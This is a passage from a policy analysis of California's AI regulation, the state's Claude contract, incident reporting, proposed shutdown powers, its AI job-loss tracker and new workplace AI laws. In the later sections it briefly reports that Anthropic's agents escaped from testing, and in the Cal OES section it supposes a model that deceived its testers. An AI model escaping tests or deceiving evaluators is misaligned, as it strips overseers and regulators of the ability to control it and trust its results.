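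Cuéllar, responding for Anthropic, was more measured. He said the company was encouraged that the report advanced discussion of issues such as independent evaluation. That falls short of agreeing to let the state shut Claude down or limit how Anthropic uses it to build better models. These two powers could cost a leading developer far more than an audit, so they would better test whether the companies' support for regulation extends to rules they dislike.

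### What binds developers now

As of early December 2026, the recommendations were not binding. SB 53 remained the main California law on frontier developers' safety practices. The two September laws set rules for auditors but let developers decide whether to seek verification under SB 813. Compulsory testing, state safety standards, shutdown orders and a cap on self-improvement would need new legislation.

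Legislators can introduce bills when they return to Sacramento on 7 December. Newsom could have acted sooner by calling a special session, an idea he had raised in September. AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes auditing of frontier AI, urged him in November to call one or use his existing powers. Becerra promised to work with the legislature from January on safety standards, independent verification, incident reporting and "real shutdown authority".

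CDT could have made independent testing a condition of its December deal with OpenAI without waiting for the legislature, but neither side has announced such a condition. Thirteen days was little time to turn the report's recommendations into contract terms. Still, California could soon ask its legislature to require independent testing that the state had not required as a customer.

### Cal OES as customer and regulator

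California's roles as Anthropic's customer and regulator overlap most at Cal OES, which uses the company's security tools and receives its reports of critical safety incidents under SB 53. Developers must report an incident to Cal OES within 15 days of discovering it. If it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate public authority within 24 hours. Large developers also send Cal OES regular summaries of the catastrophic risks they see in using their models internally.

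If Anthropic reported that the model behind its security tools had deceived its testers, Cal OES would have to decide how urgently to follow up, whom to tell, and whether to keep using the tools on state code. Stopping could leave weaknesses unrepaired, which gives the office a reason to hope the problem is minor. But the office would also be one of the first organisations to suffer if the problem were serious, so being a customer could make it more careful, especially if its security staff can see the incident report.

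Cal OES can affect what the attorney general learns, though it does not enforce SB 53. The law allows Cal OES to pass incident reports to other parts of government but does not require it to send every report to the attorney general, so a report that Cal OES treats as routine may get no further attention.

Anthropic's competitors also have reason for concern, because they must send Cal OES confidential reports about their models' failures while its staff work with Anthropic on security. The tools do not give Anthropic access to those reports, but Cal OES would be wise to separate the staff who handle them from the staff who deal with suppliers.

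Outsiders will find it hard to check how well this works, because SB 53 exempts the reports from public records requests. From 2027, Cal OES must publish a yearly summary of incidents, but it will be anonymous and combine different companies' information. It could show that developers reported ten incidents without showing whether the office responded more slowly to Anthropic's. The state auditor or a legislative committee with access to the original reports could make that comparison.

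The November recommendations would make all this more important. They would widen the definition of an incident, so Cal OES would probably receive many more reports and have less time to wait for a company to investigate first. Cal OES also advised on the recommendations. Nothing in them suggests that it tried to protect Anthropic, its supplier, since they would expand what the company has to report.

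### Whether the deal explains the change

| Decision | Anthropic | OpenAI | Safety advocates | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, September 2024 | Cautious support | Opposed | In favour | Vetoed |
| SB 53, September 2025 | Endorsed | Wanted compliance elsewhere to count | In favour | Signed |
| Chatbot bill, October 2025 | Little at stake | Trade groups opposed | Children's groups in favour | Vetoed |
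| *Claude deal, June 2026* | | | | |
| SB 813 and AB 1405, September 2026 | Endorsed | Endorsed | Fathom sponsored SB 813 | Signed |
| September order, 2026 | Shutdown aim matched developers' plans | Already building shutdown systems | Had wanted a shutdown duty since 2024 | Advice commissioned |
| November report, 2026 | Welcomed work on independent evaluation | – | Strongly in favour | Needs legislation |

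Newsom proposed much stricter rules after the deal than he had accepted before it. That counts against the simple theory that a state goes easy on AI companies once it starts buying from them. But the change was mostly in what he was willing to recommend, since SB 53, which he signed before the deal, imposed more on developers than anything he has signed after it.

The table suggests that developers' positions predict Newsom's decisions better than the purchase does. He signed frontier AI laws when Anthropic and at least one other leading developer supported them, and he vetoed the one that most of the big developers opposed. The pattern was the same before and after June 2026. It could reflect regulatory capture, or a governor who prefers to negotiate until the companies accept a workable rule, and neither explanation requires California to be a customer. The pattern rests on only three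 decisions, one of which covers two bills signed together.

The summer's incidents are the most convincing explanation for Newsom's change of tone. He cited them when he signed the September laws and again in his order, and they closely match what he asked the experts to study. They may also have changed the companies' minds. Curi reported that OpenAI shifted its position on the California bills the same week Newsom signed them. The incidents explain the September order and the November report better than they explain SB 813 and AB 1405, which were already before the legislature.

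The election calendar supports the same conclusion. The week Newsom issued his order, two other possible presidential candidates, Pritzker and Kamala Harris, were also speaking out on AI safety. A governor about to leave office is also freer to recommend rules that someone else will have to get through the legislature.

Without the Claude contract, Newsom might have called a special session or insisted on compulsory audits in September. No known document or witness suggests that the contract held him back, but his public decisions alone can't rule it out.

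A difference in how the state treated Anthropic and OpenAI would be more telling. None of the laws or recommendations gives Anthropic an exemption that OpenAI lacks. But in the week of the November report, Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach, alleging that it had misled and endangered the public by failing to put proper safeguards in place. Anthropic's agents had also escaped from testing, and at the time only Anthropic was selling its assistant through the state's SITeS portal. Bonta has not announced a similar case against Anthropic.

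This is consistent with favouritism towards a supplier, but it is weak evidence of it. The Hugging Face breach may have done more damage or been easier to prove, and Bonta may still be investigating other incidents. He is also independent of Newsom. Now that OpenAI is a supplier too, the evidence of favouritism will be stronger if Bonta settles cheaply with it, or if a later attorney general treats similar failures at Google more harshly.

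Becerra will face a harder decision if the legislature sends him a bill to cap AI self-improvement or create a power to shut models down. No California governor has yet signed a frontier AI law that both Anthropic and OpenAI opposed. If the two companies fight such a bill, he will have to decide whether to sign it over their objections while his own departments use their products.

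## How California counts job losses from AI

On 21 May 2026, five weeks before the Claude deal, Newsom signed *Executive Order N-6-26* (State of California, 2026) on what AI might do to jobs. The order mostly directs agencies to prepare reviews, plans and recommendations. It puts no duty on AI companies or on employers that replace workers with software.

| Deadline | Who | Main tasks |
|---|---|---|
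| 19 August 2026 | Labor, business and finance agencies | Review research on how AI affects jobs and on early signs of disruption |
| 19 August 2026 | Employment Development Department | Launch a dashboard using unemployment insurance data |
| 15 October 2026 | Labor agency | Review how union contracts deal with AI, and whether training programmes suit growing industries |
| 15 October 2026 | Government Operations Agency | Recommend ways to encourage AI that serves the public good |
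| 17 November 2026 | Labor agency | Recommend changes to layoff-notice law, and review severance and other support for displaced workers |
| Twice a year to the end of 2027 | Employment Development Department | Summarise what businesses say about technology's effect on hiring |

The Government Operations Agency's task could matter most to the state's own suppliers. Newsom suggested that its options might include voluntary or compulsory programmes that direct part of AI companies' revenue to useful projects the market would not fund. In the same order, he told the state's business office to help small firms adopt AI. His office explained the combination in *Governor Newsom signs first-of-its-kind executive order to prepare workers and businesses* (2026), saying it wanted Californians, "not just big tech companies", to share in the wealth AI creates.

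The dashboard appears to be the only work with a fixed deadline that is public. It came out on 25 June, almost eight weeks early. The researchers had probably started well before the order, since five weeks is very little time to build one and a grant that funded it has a 2025 number. The other reports were due to the governor, who did not require anyone to publish them, so agencies may have delivered them privately. The advice on layoff notices would have come late anyway, because Newsom had already signed a law on 30 September requiring employers to disclose when AI causes a mass layoff, according to Littler's *California Amends its WARN Act (Again)*.

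### From a benefit claim to an exposure score

The dashboard is called the California AI-Unemployment Tracker. The Employment Development Department (EDD), which pays unemployment benefits, supplies the records and hosts a copy. The California Policy Lab, a research centre at the University of California, devised the method and does the calculations, according to the EDD's *AI and the Labor Market*. The two organisations update the tracker every month.

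People who lose a job and apply for benefits pick their occupation from a list, and EDD does not verify the choice. The tracker counts these initial claims by month. The count includes claims that people reopen after going back to work for a while, so one person can appear more than once in a year.

The researchers then need to know how much of each occupation AI could do. *Technical Appendix* (Hyman, von Wachter and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways of scoring this, both of which start from a database that breaks each occupation into tasks.

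The first score, called potential exposure, comes from a 2024 study by a team of OpenAI and academic researchers. People rated 19,265 tasks for the study, and ChatGPT broke ties. A task scores 1 if a language model alone could at least halve the time it takes, 0.5 if the model would need extra software to do that, and 0 if it could not. An occupation's score is the average for its tasks, with more weight on the important ones. In a simplified example, a casino cashier has three equally important tasks that score 1, 0.5 and 0, so the job scores 0.5. California Policy Lab's *Frequently Asked Questions about the California AI-Unemployment Tracker* (2026) explains that this score means AI could affect about half of the job's tasks, and is not a prediction that the job will disappear.

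The second score, observed exposure, depends on how people use Claude. Anthropic matched conversations from December 2024 and January 2025 to tasks, and an occupation's score reflects its share of that use. Programmers account for about 6%. Proofreaders account for 0.04%, although their work counts as almost entirely exposed under the potential score. The observed score therefore depends heavily on who Claude's customers are, and it would miss an occupation whose members mostly use ChatGPT.

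Another complication is that EDD records occupations with an older and much coarser list. One of its codes covers bookkeepers, bank tellers, stock clerks and sports umpires. The researchers give everyone in that code the same potential score, 0.533, an average weighted by how many Californians hold each job. Scores of 0.49 or higher count as high exposure, so a stock clerk who chose this code would count as highly exposed, though stock clerks on their own score only 0.182. Such errors should affect trends in large groups less than claims about a particular job.

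Finally, the researchers sort the claims by occupation. Occupations with scores in the top quarter, such as customer service representatives and software developers, count as high exposure. Heavy truck drivers and nursing assistants are in the bottom quarter. They mainly compare the number of claims from each group before and after November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT. The charts use three-month averages and leave out March 2020 to January 2022, because the pandemic produced so many claims that nothing else would be visible.

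Both scores come wholly or partly from companies whose effect on jobs the state is trying to measure, and one of them, Anthropic, is now a state supplier. Newsom's order also allowed EDD to consult AI laboratories while building the dashboard. These ties are probably less serious than they look, because Anthropic released the data 16 months before the Claude deal, and the statewide result is the same with either score. The result also did not change when the researchers tried a newer version of Anthropic's data. Still, the state can keep the observed score current only if Anthropic continues to publish its usage figures.

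### What the tracker has found

*Tracking AI-Related Job Loss Using Unemployment Insurance Claims Data in California* (Hyman, von Wachter and colleagues, 2026) gives the first results, through May 2026. The researchers found no statewide surge in claims from occupations exposed to AI. These occupations accounted for 27.8% of claims in 2017–2019 and 30.3% in 2023–2025, a rise the researchers did not consider statistically significant.

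The trend was different for some groups. Among people with a bachelor's degree, claims from highly exposed occupations rose from about 13,000 a month in November 2022 to more than 22,000 in July 2023. By May 2026 they had fallen to about 16,000, still above the pre-pandemic level. In the San Francisco Bay Area, claims from highly exposed workers rose by more than 50% after ChatGPT's release and stayed high compared with the rest of the state. The information and professional services industries, which include much of the technology sector, also had a large increase in claims in 2023.

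The timing does not fit well with AI as the cause. Claims from graduates peaked eight months after ChatGPT came out, when few employers could have replaced many people with it, and then fell while the technology improved greatly. A more ordinary explanation for 2023 is that technology companies had hired too many people during the pandemic. Hyman and colleagues largely accept this for the initial rise, but find it harder to explain why claims were still high in 2025 and 2026.

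Their best evidence compares highly exposed workers in the Bay Area with highly exposed workers elsewhere in California. Claims from the two groups followed similar paths until ChatGPT's release, then diverged. But technology companies are concentrated in the Bay Area, so a slump in that industry could produce the same gap even if AI had no effect. The researchers present these comparisons as descriptive and don't claim to have measured AI's effect.

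They also tested whether the tracker could detect layoffs caused by AI. They searched the claims data for employees of six large employers that had publicly attributed mass layoffs to AI between March 2024 and April 2025. Claims had been around 100 a week and jumped in the week of the layoffs, mostly because of workers in highly exposed occupations. About 58% of those who lost their jobs filed a claim within ten weeks.

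The test shows that office workers do claim benefits, even though many people assume they find new jobs too quickly to bother. But the researchers did not run the same check on layoffs with other causes, so the test does not show that the tracker can tell AI layoffs from others. A bank that closed a call centre to save money would probably produce a similar jump in claims.

The monthly updates since then have shown no surge in unemployment claims. California Policy Lab's *California AI-Unemployment Tracker (CAIT)* gives 52,300 claims from highly exposed occupations in June, using the potential score and a three-month average. The figure was 52,800 in July and 52,200 in August. It fell to 49,900 in September, although the seasonally adjusted figure rose slightly. The seasonally adjusted figure for October, published on 12 November, was 49,800, down 1.3% from September's adjusted figure. The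 observed score gives higher totals, including 64,500 in October, but also shows no surge. The lab described all these changes as within the normal range, and plans to publish November's data on 17 December.

### People who never file a claim

Unemployment claims are a quick and fairly reliable record of employees losing their jobs and applying to the state for benefits. But AI could do a good deal of damage to people's working lives without leading to a claim.

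The largest gap in unemployment claims is people who are never hired. If a company that used to hire 20 graduates a year now hires five, the 15 who miss out have not lost a job there and cannot claim for it. Young people who are hired and then laid off may not have worked long enough to qualify. Self-employed people cannot normally claim either, which leaves out freelance translators and copywriters, whose clients can easily try a chatbot instead. Some laid-off workers don't claim because they find new work quickly, leave the workforce or don't know they are eligible. Benefits are also capped at $450 a week, so a well-paid software engineer with savings might not bother to apply.

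The tracker also counts claims without dividing them by the number of people in exposed jobs. If California has more software developers than it did in 2019, it should expect more claims from them even if each developer is no more likely to lose a job. Such growth could explain some of the increase in claims among graduates.

These gaps matter because one of the most worrying findings about AI and employment concerns young workers. In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...* (August 2026), Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen of Stanford University found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed jobs was 19% below that of their peers. California's online charts leave out claimants aged 16 to 25 because there are too few to show a steady trend, but the figures are in a public spreadsheet. In their June report, Hyman and colleagues found no disproportionate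 rise in claims among younger workers, which did not surprise them because young people are less likely to claim.

The Stanford result and the tracker are compatible because the tracker detects only layoffs, and employment also falls when companies stop hiring beginners or don't replace people who leave. If AI is mainly reducing entry-level hiring, California could report no statewide rise in layoffs for years while beginners found fewer and fewer jobs. The Stanford paper's title, which includes the phrase "no widespread displacement", is consistent with that possibility.

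### Spending, headcount and employers' own explanations

The study by Ramp and Revelio that Semafor cited looked at companies that actually bought AI, which avoids the weakness of exposure scores. Ramp's *Companies hire more after AI adoption* said earlier research had relied on guesses, surveys, exposure scores and "self-interested punditry". Ramp, which HRD's *Companies spending most on AI are hiring faster than everyone else* describes as an AI finance platform, has an interest of its own.

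The data run from January 2021 to February 2026, according to PYMNTS's *Heavy AI Spenders Are Adding Workers, Not Cutting Them*. Kharazian and colleagues found that entry-level headcount at the heaviest spenders grew by 12%, compared with 10% for total staff. This and the Stanford finding could both be true, because Ramp counted staff by company, while the Stanford researchers looked at young people in particular kinds of work. A company can hire more junior salespeople while hiring fewer junior programmers.

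The companies that spent the most on AI may also have grown without it. Fortune noted that they were more open to experimentation and used more advanced tools, such as coding agents. Even if AI caused the growth, it might not create jobs overall. A company that adopts AI may take customers from a rival, which then lays people off. Those layoffs would appear in California's tracker but not in the adopter's headcount.

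Another method is to count the job cuts that employers attribute to AI. Giella (2026), in *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job*, reported that employers had cited AI for 142,393 job cuts so far in 2026, or 21% of the total, compared with 54,694 at the same point in 2025. The count comes from Challenger, Gray and Christmas, a firm that tracks layoff announcements. Employers' explanations are not always reliable, because executives may prefer to tell investors about automation than about falling sales, or may avoid mentioning AI for fear of bad publicity.

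Suppose, though, that the 142,393 figure is exactly right. That is about 13,000 a month nationwide. California has roughly a ninth of the population, so its share would be about 1,400. If 58% of those people claimed benefits, as in the six test layoffs, the tracker would gain about 800 claims a month on top of roughly 50,000 from highly exposed occupations. The total often changes by about that much from month to month. California's real share could be larger because of its technology industry, but the statewide figure could easily miss job losses on the scale that employers report. The breakdowns by region and education are more likely to show them.

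### The state's own workforce

Newsom has promised that Claude will not replace state workers, but the state has published no figures that would test this, and his May order does not require any. The order requires EDD to gather feedback from businesses about technology and hiring, but it does not require the same feedback from state departments, which were about to get Claude at half price.

The tracker can't fill the gap as it stands. It sorts unemployment claims by industry, but its public administration category covers more than the state government, and the industry figures in the June report stop in mid-2025, a year before the deal. More recent figures would still miss the most likely way for AI to reduce public employment. A department with a tight budget would probably leave a post empty when someone retired, which wouldn't lead to an unemployment claim.

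Measuring the effect directly would not be very hard. Departments have to mark their generative AI purchases in the state's contract register, so officials could see which ones had bought Claude and when. They could then compare filled posts, vacancies and new hires at those departments with the figures elsewhere. This would be better evidence than a promise, though it would share some of the problems of Ramp's result, since a department that is already short of staff may be the first to buy.

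A state can buy AI and track the job losses it causes without contradicting itself. A government that expects AI to spread has good reason to find out whom it hurts, and refusing to buy Claude would not have protected a customer service worker at a private insurer. The California Labor and Workforce Development Agency's *Introducing The Nation’s First AI-Unemployment Tracker* (2026) lists sensible uses for the data, such as deciding where people most need retraining, help with finding a job or advice on health coverage.

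But none of those uses concerns the state's own purchases. The state has not named a level of claims at which it would slow its adoption of AI or spend more on displaced workers. Route Fifty's *California has started to track AI-related job loss* (2026) quoted Ben Hyman, who helped to build the tracker, as saying that there was "considerable speculation" about AI and job loss "but very little evidence". That is a good reason to collect data, including on the state's own workforce. A careful buyer would record how many people each department employed before its staff began using Claude, because those figures will be much harder to reconstruct when the contract comes up for renewal, probably in 2029.

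## The unions' demands and the laws on AI at work

California's unions wanted the state to go beyond counting job losses and restrict how employers use AI. In October 2025, Newsom vetoed their main attempt, Senator Jerry McNerney's bill SB 7, nicknamed the No Robo Bosses Act. It would have barred employers from relying solely on automated systems to discipline or fire people. According to the law firm Fisher Phillips, it would also have restricted the use of AI to interfere with union rights, predict workers' behaviour or infer characteristics such as religion.

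BenefitsPRO (2025) reported that McNerney counted more than 550 "bossware" products, software that monitors and manages employees, and warned that some had already led employers to fire people by mistake. Lorena Gonzalez, president of the California Labor Federation, said that "bosses should have souls."

In his veto message, quoted by HR Dive, Newsom said he shared McNerney's concern but thought the bill imposed "unfocused notification requirements" on businesses using "even the most innocuous tools" without directly addressing misuse. He also feared that employers would lose a useful way to reward good performance. He expected the state privacy agency's forthcoming rules to deal with part of the problem.

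Other union-backed AI bills also failed that year, according to Local News Matters. A bill to protect truck drivers from autonomous vehicles failed after two Newsom vetoes, and a bill against AI-powered surveillance at work did not get enough votes. All this happened at least six months before the Claude deal, so Newsom's resistance to the unions began before the purchase.

### The ultimatum of February 2026

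On 4 February 2026, Gonzalez held a news conference near the state Capitol with Liz Shuler, president of the AFL-CIO, the largest federation of American unions. The heads of five state labour federations attended, including those of Iowa, Georgia and North Carolina. Bloomberg Law's *Unions From Early Primary States Heap Pressure on Newsom Over AI* (2026) reported that labour leaders from Nevada and other important primary states wanted Newsom to be tougher on the technology industry if he hoped for their support in 2028.

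Gonzalez threatened to withhold volunteers as well as goodwill. She doubted that union members would be very motivated to canvass door to door for a candidate who ignored what was taking their jobs. Charlie Wishman, president of the Iowa federation, said Newsom should expect union members there to ask about his record on AI. The California federation planned to sponsor or support two dozen bills on AI and workers that year.

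Newsom's spokesperson, Tara Gallegos, replied that no governor had done more to regulate AI "in a way that protects workers without killing jobs or innovation." The day before the news conference, Julie Salley, a consultant to the Assembly's privacy committee, had told a group of students about the opposite pressure on the governor. The state expected an $18 billion deficit and relied increasingly on tax revenue from AI. Salley said she "wouldn't want to be the governor who caused a recession," especially if she might be running for federal office.

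### What Newsom signed and vetoed

By September the campaign had narrowed to nine AI bills. Johnson (2026) reported in *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded* that unions won seven of them. On 30 September, his last day to act on bills, Newsom vetoed the other two, which would have protected health care workers.

The labour federation, formally the California Federation of Labor Unions (2026), published a list of union-backed bills that Newsom signed in September. The list has more bills than the seven from the slate that succeeded, and one of those listed, AB 1776, is about monopolies.

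| Bill | What it does | Union sponsor | Signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 947 | Requires human review when AI drives a dismissal or disciplinary decision | Labor Federation, Teamsters | 30 September |
| SB 951 | Adds information about AI to mass layoff notices | Labor Federation | 30 September |
| AB 1331 | Bans surveillance in workplace bathrooms | Labor Federation, Teamsters | 30 September |
| AB 1883 | Bans AI surveillance that infers emotions or collects neural data | Labor Federation, Teamsters | 30 September |
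| AB 1979 | Keeps licensed professionals in charge of clinical decisions | California Nurses Association | 30 September |
| SB 928 | Bars California State University from replacing faculty with AI | California Faculty Association | Earlier in September |
| AB 2148 | Requires public school employees and contractors to be people | California Federation of Teachers | Earlier in September |
| AB 1609 | Requires businesses to provide a human customer service worker within 15 minutes of a request | Communications Workers of America | Earlier in September |
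| AB 1776 | Gives the state more tools against monopolies that hold down wages | – | Earlier in September |

The unions got only part of what they wanted on health care. AB 1979 protects the judgment of doctors, nurses and other licensed staff, but Gonzalez said there was still work to do, "especially to regulate AI in healthcare". The president of the nurses' union still called the signings "a historic day in California."

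Newsom did not grant unions everything they asked for that month. Walters (2026), in *Gavin Newsom paddles to the political right with 3 notable vetoes*, wrote that the governor had angered some unions by rejecting bills on pensions and working from home. Cost may be one reason Newsom treated these bills differently from the AI laws. A richer pension adds to public employers' costs for decades, while private companies bear most of the cost of the AI laws.

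In the Governor of California's *California's nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026), Newsom said AI should not expand opportunity "at the expense of workers and families." He also attacked President Trump for not passing comprehensive federal rules, according to ABC News' *California Gov. Gavin Newsom signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026). The unions praised him, but an AFL-CIO spokesperson told Johnson it was too soon to discuss an endorsement.

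### SB 947: dismissal and discipline

McNerney's second attempt, SB 947, takes effect on 1 July 2027. The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), defines an "automated decision system" as software based on AI, statistics or data analysis that produces a simplified output, such as a score or recommendation, to assist or replace human judgment in a way that materially affects people. The law applies to these systems but excludes spam filters, calculators and databases.

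Suppose a warehouse uses software that scores its staff and recommends dismissing the slowest. Under SB 947:

- The warehouse may not fire anyone on the score alone.
- If it relies mainly on the score, a person must corroborate the decision, for example with supervisors' evaluations, the employee's work or interviews with witnesses.
- If the reviewer cannot corroborate the score, or finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the warehouse may not use it.
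- When it tells the employee about the decision, it must also explain in writing that it relied mainly on software and that a human reviewed the result, and give a contact.
- The employee can ask for a description of their own data that the software used.

Employers also may not use these systems to infer characteristics such as race or religion, or to predict which workers will exercise their legal rights and punish them for it.

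The human review could be quite limited. The reviewer may corroborate the score with the same data that produced it, which would catch a miscalculation but might miss a faulty scanner that recorded someone as idle. The text also does not define "primarily", so an employer could describe the score as one factor among several. McNerney's law makes that harder by putting the burden of proof on the employer. Once someone shows that the employer used software in the decision, the employer must prove that it did not rely mainly on the software, or that it followed the rules.

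The state's Labor Commissioner or a public prosecutor can enforce the law, and each violation carries a $500 penalty. Workers cannot sue under it. An earlier version of the bill, shown in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026), would have let them. Legislators removed that right and gave the Labor Commissioner the power to act, where the earlier version "require[d]" the commissioner to do so. They also replaced the employee's right to a copy of 12 months of data with a right to a description.

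Another amendment probably excluded drivers whom a company treats as independent contractors. Earlier versions of the bill protected "workers" and covered "deactivation", the term app companies use for cutting off a driver or courier. The final rules protect "employees" and cover dismissal and discipline. Legislators also narrowed the definition of the software. As introduced, the bill covered any computational process that "makes a decision or facilitates human decision making", according to Fisher Phillips (2026).

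SB 947 deals with most of Newsom's 2025 objections. Employers do not have to notify staff before using AI, a change that Local News Matters described as a nod to Newsom. The law focuses on one kind of misuse, and its human review rule does not apply to bonuses or promotions. A notice given under the law can replace similar notices under other state laws, although businesses must still follow the privacy agency's rules. Newsom could have signed the bill without changing his mind, so his signature is weaker evidence of union pressure than the contrast with SB 7 suggests.

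### SB 951: layoffs caused by AI

California already required larger employers to give 60 days' notice of a mass layoff. SB 951, by Senator Eloise Gómez Reyes, adds requirements for the notice when AI or other automation causes the layoff "in whole or in substantial part". The employer must give the number, occupations and locations of the jobs affected, the tasks it will automate and the type of system responsible. It must also put "This notice is for a technology displacement" at the top. The state's Employment Development Department will publish summaries of the notices and a statewide total every quarter.

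The law sets no start date, so it should take effect on 1 January 2027 under California's usual rule. According to GovBuddy's *SB 951* (2026), it covers layoffs of 50 or more people within 30 days at workplaces with at least 75 staff, so a company that lays off 40 people because of AI does not have to send a notice.

Reyes originally proposed much more. The law firm Ogletree Deakins reported that her bill would have required 90 days' notice when AI eliminated the jobs of 25 workers or a quarter of the workforce, whichever was less. Displaced workers would also have had the first chance to bid for other jobs at the company.

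Legislators also dropped a requirement that employers report a "technological cessation in hiring", meaning that they had permanently stopped hiring for a type of job because of AI. These reports would have helped fill the largest gap in the state's unemployment tracker, which cannot count people who were never hired. Instead, EDD must report to the legislature on AI and hiring by 1 January 2028, and may recommend a notice requirement then.

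The notices could still give the state better evidence than it has now, though that evidence will depend on what employers admit. In an analysis of an earlier version, the California State Assembly noted that policymakers lacked reliable data on when and where AI contributed to layoffs.

### AB 1331 and AB 1883: surveillance

Assemblymember Sade Elhawary's AB 1331 started as a broad limit on workplace surveillance and ended as a ban on surveillance in bathrooms. An earlier version, summarised in GovBuddy's *AB 1331* (2026), would also have protected locker rooms, break rooms and workers' off-duty hours. Under the final law, employees can usually leave tracking devices outside the bathroom. Employers may still record when someone enters and leaves, and can require staff to carry an identity badge inside if it has no audio or video recording and no built-in AI.

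The labour federation described AB 1331 as a ban on AI surveillance in bathrooms. The bill does protect privacy, but it has very little to do with AI, since it applies equally to ordinary cameras.

AB 1883, by Assemblymember Isaac Bryan, bars employers from using AI surveillance tools to recognise, infer or predict a person's emotional state, or to collect data from their nervous system. GovBuddy's *AB 1883* (2026) summarises an earlier version that would also have restricted facial recognition and the analysis of how people walk, and would have let employees sue.

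Nicolle Pillion's job shows why the wording of AB 1883 could cause disputes. She answers patients' calls for the health care company Kaiser Permanente, and told Johnson that software scoring her empathy has trouble with her hoarse voice. AB 1883 should forbid the software if it infers what she feels, but Kaiser might argue that it measures how a call sounds to the patient rather than what she feels.

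Both laws should take effect on 1 January 2027. The Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors enforce them, with penalties of up to $500 per violation.

### The state as an employer

The state will soon have to follow three of the four laws in managing its own staff.

| Law | Does it cover state departments? | What it means for their use of Claude |
|---|---|---|
| SB 947 | Yes, all branches of state government | A human must check a recommendation to fire or discipline someone |
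| SB 951 | Apparently not | A department need not report that AI replaced its staff |
| AB 1331 | Yes | Almost nothing |
| AB 1883 | Yes, including the public universities | A department may not use it in a tool that monitors employees' emotions |

Whether SB 947 applies depends on how a department uses Claude. If a manager asked Claude to rank employees for dismissal and relied mainly on the ranking, the law would apply. It probably would not apply if the manager made the decision and then asked Claude to draft the letter. Drafting a letter is much closer to the office work the state's contract covers. The University of California comes under SB 947 only if its regents agree.

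Enforcement could be awkward because the Labor Commissioner works within the same state government as the departments. Legislators removed the right to sue, which would have been especially useful to a state employee who doubted that one part of the administration would pursue another. Public prosecutors can act independently, but they may have little interest in a $500 penalty.

SB 951 covers "industrial or commercial" facilities and, unlike the other three laws, does not mention public bodies. The state can therefore cut jobs because of Claude without sending the notice it now requires from private companies.

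Local governments had campaigned against including public employers. RCRC's *Bill of the Week* (2026), from an association of rural counties, objected on 20 August that an agency could have to report leaving a vacant post unfilled because technology had made it more efficient. A week later, CSAC's *Legislating Against the Clock* (2026), from the statewide counties' association, announced that legislators had removed public employers' duty to report halts in hiring. The counties' coalition then dropped its opposition.

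As state departments adopt Claude, they could shrink in the same way. If they had to report hiring cessations, the public might have learned which departments had stopped hiring because of AI. Nothing suggests that Newsom or Anthropic asked for the change, and the final law does not require private employers to report hiring cessations either. Still, governments that use AI objected to disclosing its effects on their own jobs, and they got the change they wanted two months after the Claude deal.

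The state had a financial interest in the surveillance bills as well. The Senate Committee on Appropriations warned in *AB 1331* (2025) that the broader version would impose costs on the state "as a direct employer", depending on how its roughly 200 departments used such tools. That warning came ten months before the deal, so the state had a reason to dislike the rules that did not depend on a contract with Anthropic.

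California State University lecturers now have firmer protection than most state workers, because SB 928 bars the university from replacing its faculty with AI. An office worker at the Department of Motor Vehicles, by contrast, has Newsom's promise that Claude will not replace people.

### Employers' objections and labour's replies

The California Chamber of Commerce opposed SB 947 and SB 951 because of compliance costs and possible penalties, according to Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026). The California Farm Bureau's *Automated Decision-Making System, Tech Displacement Notification Bills Clear Senate* (2026) raised similar concerns about both bills in May, including legal liability.

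Amendments greatly weakened the argument about cost. A company covered by SB 951 already has to write a layoff notice, and now has to add a few facts it should know. SB 947 requires more work, but an employer probably should not dismiss a worker if it cannot spare someone to check the decision.

The complaint about vagueness is stronger. The rural counties objected that employers weigh many factors, including budgets and demand, when deciding whether to fill a job, and that SB 951 did not define a "substantial" role for AI. The final law still uses the word without defining it, so a cautious employer may report too much, and one that wants to hide the role of AI has an excuse to report nothing.

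Labour's main reply was that software can make serious mistakes about people's livelihoods when nobody checks it. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 947* (2026) also warned that relying on these systems for life-changing decisions can be dangerous. Union leaders also pointed to public support. In a 2025 Gallup poll, 80% of Americans wanted rules to protect them from AI even if that slowed innovation. The poll doesn't show whether these particular rules will work.

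### Why the laws cost AI developers little

The four main laws impose duties on employers that use AI, so Newsom could sign them without requiring much of the companies that build it. If a firm dismisses someone on Claude's recommendation without a human check, the firm owes the penalty, not Anthropic. Like any employer, Anthropic and OpenAI must follow the laws with their own staff, but they do not have to change their models. The labour laws are therefore a poor test of whether buying Claude made Newsom more lenient towards Anthropic.

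An earlier version of SB 951 would have required employers that stopped hiring because of AI to name the company that developed, sold or leased the product. Under the final law, a layoff notice only has to give the category or type of system, so EDD could publish notices for years without mentioning Claude or ChatGPT.

Developers could still lose some business. A company that must provide a human customer service worker within 15 minutes has less reason to replace its whole call centre with a chatbot, and schools cannot buy an AI teacher. SB 947 may also reduce demand for software that automates dismissals, though this is likely to hurt specialised "bossware" companies more than Anthropic.

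Shuler said the bills became law despite a "massive corporate lobbying campaign" and millions of dollars spent against them. She did not say how much of the money came from AI developers. Meta, both an AI developer and a large employer, spent $4.6 million on lobbying in California in 2025, while Anthropic spent $200,000. Those totals cover all of each company's lobbying in the state, so they do not show what either spent on labour bills.

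## What Newsom's expected presidential run adds

As of early December 2026, Newsom had not said whether he would run for president. In September he told the Associated Press, "Honestly, I don't know," but left open the possibility of announcing a decision by the end of the year, according to ABC News' *California made Gavin Newsom famous* (2026). In mid-November, KFBK News Radio's *Newsom To Decide On 2028 Presidential Bid By January* (2026) reported that he would decide in early January, after talking to his family. The KFBK item is short and AI-assisted, so the date may not be firm.

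Newsom was already travelling like a presidential candidate. In the first week of September, on his third visit to South Carolina of the midterm season, he held eight public events and raised money for Democrats there. Vendors outside sold "Gavin 2028" buttons. The party has chosen the state to hold its first primary of 2028, as Jackson and Schechter noted in *Newsom raises cash for SC Dems* (2026).

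ABC News called Newsom an early front-runner. The field has not formed, so the label reflects his fame more than his support among Democratic voters. One woman at his event in Summerville thought supporting him could be "risky" simply because he comes from California.

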